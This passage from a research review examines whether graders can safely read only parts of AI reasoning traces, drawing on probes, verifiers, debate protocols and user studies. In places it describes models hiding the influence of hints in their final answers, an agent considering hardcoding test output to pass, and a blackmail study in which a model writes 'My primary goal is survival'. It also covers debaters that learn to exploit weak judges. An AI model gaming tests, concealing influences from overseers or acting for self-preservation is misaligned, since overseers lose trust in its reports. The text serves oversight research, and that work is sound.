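Late text can also overturn an answer that looks settled. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 is asked to predict the output of a line of Python 3. It first applies the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the wrong option rises to 90%. At step 38 the model corrects for the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another answer. A grader who stopped reading when the probe reached 90% would have recorded the wrong answer.

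Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces had about 2 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief overstates a difference of this size. A "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but it also appears when the probe shows none.

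The timing is even less reliable. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as in other text, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift instead. A grader therefore can't assume that the step where the model writes "wait" is the step where its answer changes.

Early stopping shows roughly how much the late text improves accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97%. In both cases, the remaining text increased the number of right answers by about 3%. It may have corrected more mistakes than that, because it may also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

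Li and colleagues found larger gains when they made models check their work by appending to the trace a sentence that began a step-by-step verification. On 40 logic puzzles, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 27.5% to 77.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 40%, although a starting score of zero on four-option questions suggests that many of its first attempts didn't produce a usable answer. The check sometimes lowered accuracy, as when Llama fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA. Because the researchers prompted these checks, the results show that late text can change the answer, but not how often it usually does.

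### Reading the curve

Someone who can run the model can tell these traces apart from a few cuts. The procedure is to cut the trace at several points, draw 100 rollouts from each, and plot the share that end at the trace's own answer. With invented numbers, the main shapes are:

| Kind of trace | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turning point | 20% | 22% | 21% | 88% | 100% |
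| Many small shifts | 20% | 41% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| Same answer throughout | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

The end needs no rollouts, so this takes 400 in all, a small fraction of what it takes to resample every sentence.

A rise between two cuts could still be a sudden jump or a gradual slope, and a cut halfway between them helps show which. In the first trace, the rise of 67 points between 50% and 75% would fall almost entirely on one side of the new cut, and repeating this narrows the jump down to a sentence or two. In the second trace, a rise of about 20 points would split into two of about 10, which is already close to the noise with 100 rollouts. When the rises keep shrinking like this, no single sentence is responsible, and drawing more rollouts at a few widely spaced cuts is better than testing individual sentences.

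The plot should also show the other answers. If the rollouts before a jump are spread over several answers, no answer was close to settled. If nearly all of them end at the same answer and the jump is to a different one, the trace overturned a nearly settled answer, and the grader should read the text around the jump especially carefully. Widely spaced cuts can miss a shift that reverses before the next cut.

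The flat curve in the third row is the easiest to misread. It shows that the model will nearly always reach this answer, but the model may not have reached it yet. For example, a model might get a long multiplication right 97% of the time when it writes out its working. Removing any one line would hardly change that, because the model would write the line again. But if it couldn't write any working, it would almost never get the answer right.

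Forcing an immediate answer at each cut separates the two cases. If the forced answer is right at the start, the model had probably settled on it. If forced answers are poor until late in the trace, the model needed the text to reach its answer. Forced answers can lag behind what a probe finds, as they did in Boppana and colleagues' smaller models, so a poor forced answer is weaker evidence than a good one.

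None of these curves reveals a hint if the hint stays in the prompt. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 20% of rollouts from the question alone and 45% when the prompt includes the hint. The curve for the hinted trace will start at 45%. To find the 25-point difference, a researcher has to suspect the hint, remove it and compare the two starting points.

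## Ways to let a grader read less of a trace

No method described so far finds the decisive step often enough for a grader to read only that step. Several procedures still let the grader read less, by selecting extracts, rewriting the trace in a shorter form, or having another model do most of the reading. The grader then misses part of the original trace, which may be harmless when checking only whether a solution is correct but serious when judging how the model behaved.

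### Random steps

Any way of choosing steps should at least beat choosing them at random. If one sentence in a trace of 144 is bad, a grader who reads ten random sentences has a 10 in 144 chance of finding it, or 7%. For a 90% chance, the grader would have to read 130 sentences. The odds improve quickly when there is more to find:

| Bad sentences among 144 | Chance that ten random sentences include one |
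|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 79% |

These figures are for a grader that can recognise a bad sentence without its context. Graders often can't, because a step that builds on an earlier mistake can look fine by itself.

Random reading has one advantage over every detector, because a model can't learn which sentences a random draw will pick. A model trained against a detector may learn to write errors that the detector misses.

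### A flagged step and its premises

A grader can instead start from a flagged step and add only the earlier steps that it depends on. The procedure is:

1. A detector flags a step.
2. Another model, or a method such as attention suppression, lists the earlier steps that the flagged one uses.
3. The grader reads the question, those premises and the flagged step.
4. If a premise looks doubtful, the grader looks up its premises in turn.

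In the pen trace, a flag on step 6 ("so the stated 10% discount is not used") leads back to step 5, the 400-euro rule. Step 5 has no premise in the question or the earlier steps, so the grader can see that the model made it up. If every step in a long trace had two premises, a grader following them back three levels would read at most 15 steps. This method depends on a complete list of premises. The list can't include an assumption the model never wrote down, and if a model overlooks a dependency, the grader can't follow that path back to the error.

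*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a related kind of judge on agents that operate desktop software. Each of its 1,000 tasks has a checklist of about seven conditions that a program can verify from the application's files and settings. The judging model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and picks a few steps likely to contain evidence for each condition. It then scores the conditions from the screenshots taken at those steps, and can request more screenshots if needed.

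On 120 completed tasks, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 95 and the checking program agreed on 113. On single checklist items, the judge matched the human annotators 92.2% of the time, and the program matched them 97.3% of the time. These results compare the judge with a program, so they don't measure how partial reading affects the judge's accuracy. That would require a score for the same judge looking at every screenshot, which Wei and colleagues don't give.

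Some of the reported failures would probably fool even a judge who saw the whole trace. For example, an agent may type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, or format the wrong selection, and the screen still looks almost right. In other cases, the evidence was in terminal output that had scrolled off the screen, so more screenshots might have helped.

The comparison also gives the checking programs an advantage, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with a condition that no program could reliably check and repaired the programs over several rounds on other tasks. Before those repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 tasks, only six percentage points more than the judge.

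The judge reads the agent's whole written record before choosing where to look, so it doesn't reduce the amount of text read. It also depends on that record being accurate. If an agent writes that it saved a file when the save failed, the judge may never look at that step.

### A shortened solution

Wu and colleagues shorten the trace before their detector, the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), reads it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the trace as a direct solution, keeping the calculations and case analyses and removing abandoned attempts, repeated calculations and discarded assumptions. OPV reads only this rewrite and identifies the first error in it.

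A good summary of the pen trace would leave out the corrected slip and keep the invented rule, so the first error in the summary would also be the decisive one.

Reasoning models usually write up their solution after they finish thinking. Wu and colleagues tried using these write-ups but found that they left out crucial intermediate steps and that changing the prompt didn't fix this. So they had DeepSeek-V3 summarise the reasoning again.

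OPV was trained on expert labels for more than 40,000 shortened solutions. In each round, the current OPV judged every solution several times, and the experts mostly labeled those on which its verdicts varied most. Another 20% were chosen at random from the solutions it judged consistently, so that the experts could also catch verdicts that were consistent but wrong.

Three experts independently marked the first error in each solution, with a reference solution to help them. They let a flawed step pass if two or three sentences would fix it and it came before the first definite error. Wu and colleagues kept a label if all three experts found the solution correct, or if at least two placed an error within a window of two steps.

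They set aside about 2,200 labelled solutions as a test set, OPV-Bench, of which about half contain an error. The scores below use their version of F1 and the majority of eight verdicts, without a reference answer:

| Model | Exact F1 | Any-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 74.7 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on which OPV is based | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.0 | 70.4 |
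| gpt-oss-120b | 64.1 | 75.4 |

OPV's score of 83.1 in the abstract is the any-error figure. The accuracies behind these scores imply that OPV noticed an error but flagged the wrong step in about 23% of the flawed solutions, and that gpt-oss-120b did so in about 36%. A wrong flag matters less here than in a full trace because the shortened solutions average about seven steps, so a grader who distrusts the flag can read every step.

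OPV may lead partly because it learned the labelling rules, including the tolerance for small flaws, from examples the other models didn't have. On ProcessBench, which has different rules, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than OPV.

Wu and colleagues report no separate test of whether the summaries are faithful to the traces. The closest evidence comes from their use of OPV to check 674,000 public mathematical solutions that others had screened only by their final answers. OPV flagged 53,700 of them, and experts agreed with 44 of the 50 flags they reviewed. Two of the other six were correct solutions whose summaries had introduced logical gaps. These summaries were the models' own write-ups, so they provide little evidence about the faithfulness of DeepSeek-V3's summaries.

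The check could catch a summary that makes sound reasoning look flawed, but not one that hides a flaw in the trace by correcting it. OPV would pass such a summary, and the experts reviewed only what OPV flagged. The expert labels wouldn't reveal the correction either, because they apply to the summary rather than the trace.

The prompt for DeepSeek-V3 gives some reason to worry that the rewrite could hide gaps in the original reasoning. It describes the text to be rewritten as a "standard solution" and requires a result with "no logical gaps". It also forbids adding anything new, but a model prompted to treat the solution as correct could easily fill in a missing step. The result may still be a correct solution that someone can use, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find where the original reasoning went wrong.

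### The answer text alone

The shortest extract is the text that the user sees, without the reasoning before it. A grader with an answer key can use it to check whether the answer is right, but can miss bad reasoning. Wu and colleagues estimate from the 44 flags that the experts upheld that at least 7% of the 674,000 solutions contain a reasoning error, although all of them had passed a check of the final answer.

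The answer text can also hide what influenced the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. Young took the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, and searched the trace and the answer text separately for words connected with the hint:

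| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Trace doesn't | 48 | 1,236 |

The 5,820 cases in which only the trace mentions the hint are 55.4% of all cases and 63% of those in which the trace mentions it. A grader who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in 33% of all cases, compared with 88% for a grader who read only the traces.

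The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer. A rule about reading only the answer could therefore work for one model and fail badly for another.

These measurements are rough, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a text of several thousand tokens is more likely to contain one by chance than a short answer. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong option without a hint, but those cases still count as influenced. For some models, though, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

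A model that leaves the hint out of its answer isn't necessarily concealing it, since someone who asks a physics question may not expect a list of everything the model considered. But a grader who reads only the answer will still miss the hint's influence, which is visible only in the reasoning.

### Filtering solutions before an expert reads them

When experts are scarce, having them read fewer solutions may help more than having them read fewer steps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers problems for which correct solutions are rare and valuable. A filter for such problems should almost never discard a correct solution, and should reject as many wrong ones as it can within that limit. The paper's filter, OSVerify, has two parts.

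In OSVerify, a proposer looks for possible errors. It splits the solution into halves and quarters, then examines the whole, each half and each quarter separately. A validator judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is not a real error, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any proposed error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to the expert.

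Nie and colleagues compared this with judging the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes to reject. They allowed each method to discard at most 5% of the correct solutions. With gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, the methods rejected these shares of the wrong ones:

| Test set | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
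| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If *p* is the share of solutions that are correct, *F* the share of correct ones that the filter discards and *R* the share of wrong ones that it rejects, then the expert reads, for each correct solution kept,

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

solutions. Suppose that 5% of the solutions to a set of research problems are correct. Without a filter, the expert reads 20 for every correct one. With the rates for FirstProof-Eval, voting reduces this to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9.

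The results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation. A user would have to set the threshold in advance, and might lose more correct solutions than planned or reject fewer wrong ones. The figure for untrained OSVerify on Putnam100 is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 points across repeated samples.

Checking a specific objection seems easier than searching for one. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions on FirstProof-Eval, it ranked a wrong one as more suspect than a correct one 68% of the time. On the corresponding measure for single proposed errors, it reached 90%. The model was still given the complete solution when it judged each proposed error, because Nie and colleagues were concerned that judging pieces without their context can produce false objections. Their experiment therefore supports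 telling a grader where to look, but it doesn't test whether a grader could read only the objection and the step it concerns.

An expert also has to read all of a solution in which the filter finds no serious error, because about four in ten wrong solutions on FirstProof-Eval passed the filter.

### Debate over one disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models whose knowledge exceeds their own. Two models argue about an answer and a judge decides which one is right. In the recursive form, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check directly.

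Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and their disagreement turns out to be about which version of the library the company is running, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

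The same idea works on a reasoning trace if the opponent knows where the error is. The debaters divide a 144-sentence trace in half, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After at most eight rounds they reach a single sentence, which the judge reads together with the results it relies on. On the pen trace, the opponent could go straight to step 5, and the judge would need only that step and the question.

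In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study debates in which the debaters write out their reasoning in full. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough however long the reasoning is, and that each judgement can concern a single step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the debaters need only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use one model instead of two opponents for the same kind of problem.

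The condition is that a careful person with unlimited patience could have checked the written reasoning from beginning to end. In the software example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning people can check may be far too long for a model to write, even when a version another model can check is short. An ordinary reasoning trace may also fail the condition, because models skip steps that seem obvious to them.

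### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate fails if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this happening when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

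Their simplest illustration uses a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can run a test that shows the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. One of these must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, which no known method can find. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, nearly every piece the judge inspects will be true.

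Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They worry more about the physics arguments, which looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater usually has several false ones to build on without knowing which ones are false.

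They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. A random search would do this if the argument is short, or if only many flaws together could make it fail. For long arguments that a single error can overturn, debate is therefore no better than the random reading described above.

Detectors have a similar problem with ordinary traces. On the hard physics questions, they often flagged a trace without finding its first false step. No one had deliberately hidden these steps, so a debate opponent could miss a false step even if the model that wrote the trace was honest.

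### Betting on probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, which removes the need to name the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left. Alice earns points to the extent that Bob was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction.

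Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four parts, three true and one false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which is false. In the original form of debate, Bob has to pick the false part and will usually pick the wrong one. In this version, he can reject the claim without locating the error, by giving each part a 75% chance of being true and saying that exactly one is false. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for some part, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average she gains nothing.

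But Bob can also use this tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all four parts are true and Alice knows it. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and says that no two would fail together, which leaves the conclusion with a 60% chance. Alice can prove him wrong about any one part, but that shows an error of only 10 points, while he has lowered the conclusion's probability by 40.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The protocol raises the stakes by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses by the end. In their example, a claim rests on what most published studies find, and two thirds of the studies support it. This argument has *ρ* = 4 however many studies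 there are, because many of them would have to be wrong at once to change the conclusion.

A proof is much less stable. If all *q* steps must hold, then *ρ* = *q*, as in the example with four parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a saving over checking the full argument when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, so the method looks better suited to weighing evidence than to checking a long derivation. The bound on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra part per round, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

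Bob can defeat a correct argument if it isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. The work is theoretical, and the current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### What judges do with a debate

Experiments with debate have mostly tested the simpler question of whether reading a short exchange helps the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges read all of them.

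Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. These percentages fit a group of 92 people in which 15 more were right after the debate. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so the judges started below chance and finished moderately above it. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The effect varied when models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

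This is some evidence that opposing arguments help people judge claims they can't check themselves. We can't infer much from it about reading one step of a trace, because the debaters argued about facts and there was no trace to examine. The mixed results for models matter to anyone who would use a cheaper model as the judge. Carro and colleagues also mention recent work in which debaters trained against a weaker judge model learned to exploit its mistakes.

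### Correctness and conduct

These procedures help most when the grader is judging whether a solution is correct. A grader can judge a written proof without knowing how anyone found it, so it loses nothing when a faithful summary leaves out a failed attempt. Wu and colleagues, for example, instruct their verifier to count a solution that tries several approaches as correct if the conclusion is right and at least one approach is sound.

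Conduct is different, because a proper step doesn't cancel an improper one. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that adds up invoices. The agent writes that the test checks only the printed total, so the program could just print the expected number. It decides against this because someone might read the code, and repairs the program properly. A summary would describe the repair and could leave out the abandoned idea, which has no bearing on whether the program works. But that idea shows that the agent considered cheating and held back because it might be caught.

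Nie and colleagues' validator would discard such a passage for a similar reason, because it keeps only errors that invalidate the solution. A filter on causal importance could also discard more alarming sentences. In the blackmail study, sentences about self-preservation had no detectable effect on the decision, so a grader who read only the influential sentences might never see "My primary goal is survival."

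Reading only the answer carries a particular risk here because two of Young's hint types directly concern conduct. One offered the model information it wasn't supposed to have, and the other told it how the grader worked. When models chose the answer these hints pointed to, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 63% and 56% of cases respectively. The figure was 39% for the professor's opinion, which is a more innocent hint.

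A grader who judges conduct can read only excerpts, as long as they are chosen from the whole trace for their bearing on conduct. A model could read the full trace and quote every passage that bears on honesty, permission or intent, with enough of the surrounding text to show what the agent did next. Missing context can make conduct look better or worse than it was. For example, an agent that considers a shortcut and rejects it because the user wouldn't want it has behaved well, but it would look bad if the quotation stopped before the rejection.

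Debate may also help find misconduct without the grader reading the whole trace, because an opponent who wins by quoting an improper passage has a reason to search for one. The judge can then confirm the misconduct by checking that the passage is in the trace and reading the text around it. But quotations can't show that the rest of the trace is free of misconduct. Even the full text may not show this, because the trace never mentions some influences, such as the hints in the nudged traces.

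## Checking whether partial reading is safe

A grader who reads only part of a trace will miss any fault in the rest, but may notice more of the faults in the part they do read. Before letting graders skip steps, a developer can measure both effects on traces like those the graders will judge.

### Coverage and recognition

Coverage is the chance that the fault lies in the text the grader sees. Recognition is the chance that the grader notices the fault when it is there. Full reading has a coverage of 1, so partial reading catches more faults only if

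coverage × recognition in the partial text > recognition in the full text

In an illustrative set of 50 faulty traces, partial reading with a coverage of 0.8 and a recognition rate of 0.9 catches 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36 faults on average. Full readers who recognise 75% of the faults catch 37.5 on average, so partial reading does slightly worse even though its readers recognise a larger share of the faults they see. At these recognition rates, partial reading breaks even at a coverage of 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83.

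Skipping traces with no flagged step lowers coverage. On the hard physics problems, when the monitors had no reference answer, reading the flagged step and everything before it would have covered only 47% of the errors. A grader who caught every error in that text would still catch fewer than one who read the full traces and noticed half of the errors.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "coverage" differently, to mean how much of the reasoning behind an answer appears in the trace. Low coverage in this sense limits graders whether they read the whole trace or only part of it.

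### Whether less text improves recognition

There is some evidence that model graders find more mistakes when they read only the relevant part of a solution. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had models check each step of a solution using either all the earlier steps or only the premises the step relies on. On grade-school problems with wrong answers, Llama-3.1-70B identified 61% of the mistaken steps with the full context and 75% with only the premises. GPT-4o improved from 48% to 55%. But both models also accepted fewer of the sound steps, with the share falling from 97% to 89% for Llama and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4o.

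The models still checked every step, so no fault fell outside what they read. If a partial reader's recognition improved by the same amount, partial reading would do better than full reading only with coverage above 0.81 for Llama or 0.87 for GPT-4o. These thresholds are rough because another model supplied the labels, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they inspected.

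In a different setting, *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that six model judges were best at telling good actions from bad ones when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. Reviewing longer stretches mainly made them reject more often.

### Comparing readers on the same traces

The most direct test gives three groups of graders different versions of each trace. One group reads the full text. Another reads what the proposed procedure would show them, such as the flagged step and its premises. A third reads randomly chosen passages with the same total length as the flagged text. All three groups get the question.

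Comparing flagged text with full text shows what the grader loses or gains by skipping the rest. Comparing it with randomly chosen text shows whether the flags help or whether any short extract would work as well. Human graders should see each trace in only one version, because they can't forget what they have read. If groups of graders swap versions between batches of traces, every trace is read in all three versions. Model graders can judge all three versions of a trace in separate calls.

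The experiment also needs clean traces, because a grader can catch every fault by rejecting every trace. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which had one inserted fault. The judge caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones.

A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply seemed to do better. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on the type, for four types that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected any of them, because it saw exactly the same text in the clean version of each run, and it flagged those versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends pairing each faulty run with its clean version and subtracting one flag rate from the other:

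discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean versions

This judge's discrimination was 0 on all four types of fault. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so its discrimination was 1.

All the groups also need the same instructions. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only about the reply, discrimination on those faults fell to 0.69. If full readers had to give an overall verdict while partial readers had to look for errors, the effect of the instructions could be mistaken for a benefit of partial reading.

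Full readers' verdicts shouldn't be treated as the truth, because full readers can miss faults too. In another part of the test, the agent's reply ended with an invented promise, worded in one of four ways. The judge that checked every step flagged one wording in all 8 runs but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Scoring partial readers against this judge would count most of these faults as correct work.

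### Faults of known position

To calculate coverage, researchers have to know where each fault is. They can insert faults into sound traces so that they know the locations, but inserted faults can be too easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a simple classifier that evaluates each step using only the words in that step. It found the inserted error in all 311 agent runs, each 30 steps long. Without the agent's reasoning as input, its accuracy dropped to 21%.

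A grader who recognises inserted text by its style would do well with a single flagged step but might do much worse on natural mistakes. A quick check is to first run a classifier that tries to spot the inserted faults by style. If it finds them far more often than chance, the researcher should insert them another way. Natural mistakes can also be harder for other reasons. Mukherjee and colleagues inserted errors into correct solutions and rewrote the later steps to match. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o, when it saw only the premises, correctly classified 87% of the steps in these altered solutions, but only 65% in solutions with natural mistakes.

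It is best to include natural faults as well, even though trained annotators often disagree about where they occur. For these traces, the researcher can calculate coverage twice, first counting a fault as covered if the text includes any step that an annotator marked, and then only if it includes every marked step.

### Reporting right-answer traces separately

A good overall result can hide a failure on traces whose answer is right. Here are some invented results for 200 faulty traces:

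| Text the grader reads | Caught, wrong answer | Caught, right answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 120 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 72% |
| Flagged text | 136 of 160 | 12 of 40 | 74% |
| Random text of the same length | 16 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 10% |

Partial reading looks slightly better overall, but it catches only half as many of the faults that checking the answer would miss. The right-answer column matters most if the developer already has an answer key.

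Flags may also be less reliable on these traces. In *EngTrace* (2025), which tests models on engineering problems, experts confirmed 64% of an automatic check's flags overall, but only 7 of the 15 in solutions with a correct answer. Fifteen flags are too few for a firm estimate, but the difference is a good reason to measure reliability separately for solutions with correct answers.

The number of traces matters as well. With 50 faulty traces in each group, the difference between two catch rates near 75% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 36 and 37.5 in the earlier example would be indistinguishable. For a gap that small to be twice its standard error, each group would need roughly 1,700 faulty traces, compared with about 160 for a loss of ten points. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.

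### Existing comparisons

No published study appears to have tested graders, whether human or model, on full, flagged and random text from the same reasoning traces. The closest studies make only part of this comparison. The research group Aether reports that having a model extract passages and then evaluate them caught 12 percentage points more misbehaviour than simple monitoring of the trace, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mukherjee and colleagues compare two amounts of context but check every step.

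*Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) comes closest to testing whether human graders can safely read only part of a record. A reviewer judged 153 answers from a data-analysis agent, first from excerpts of up to 100 characters and then from the full record. The two judgements agreed in 136 cases (89%). The excerpts were better for confirming that an answer was wrong than for confirming that it was right. Some of the disagreements arose because an excerpt had cut off the answer or buried it in other text.

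The reviewer only had to find a number and compare it with the known answer, which is much easier than finding a flaw in an argument. Only one reviewer took part, and that person could see the automatic grades while reading the excerpts. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well people would judge reasoning from excerpts.

### How presentation changes the verdict

Graders can reach different verdicts on the same work depending on what surrounds it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models the job of accepting or rejecting restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single stated requirement, and the customer review that exposed the violation was always visible. The researchers changed only the account of how an assistant had supposedly reached the recommendation. The averages below are for reviews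 that didn't name the restaurant they described:

| Account shown to the model | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 100% | 60% |
| The same, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% |

The detailed accounts made some of the models reject more good work, but did not lead the models to accept bad work. One Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. The Qwen model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so its stated confidence would not have revealed the problem.

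About 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that explanation and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. In the three models most affected by the accounts, false alarms still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

This suggests that a grader who reads extracts should get clear labels, such as the step's number and the case or variable it concerns. Leaving out a model's assurances that it has checked its work may also help. But Chen and colleagues wrote the accounts from templates and kept the decisive evidence in view, so their results don't show what happens when the fault is hidden or lies in the reasoning itself. They also didn't test human graders.

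Human readers have shown the opposite weakness. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model marks the facts in the question and colours the places in its answer that use them. The 63 participants judged whether answers were right, with up to two minutes for each. Some saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
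|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

The highlights saved a quarter of the time but made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Based on these figures, highlights would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers were right. The drop in accuracy on wrong answers is also better supported than the gain on right ones. If the published spreads are standard deviations across participants and the groups were about equal in size, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain is less than one.

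These highlights show where an answer uses the question, so they may reassure readers in a way that an error flag would not. Error flags could bias readers the other way by making sound steps look suspicious. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) tested 1,337 online workers who classified documents. Good highlighting did not make them significantly more accurate than no highlighting, and bad highlighting could make them less accurate.

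A better layout can also help graders without hiding any of the reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people short mathematical solutions, most with an inserted error, as plain text or in one of three interactive layouts. The interactive layouts included a summary of the problem and colour-coded values, and two of them showed one step at a time. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive layouts, and people were also slightly faster with the interactive layouts. A fair test of partial reading should therefore give full readers a good layout too, because otherwise a gain from the layout may be mistaken for a gain from reading less.

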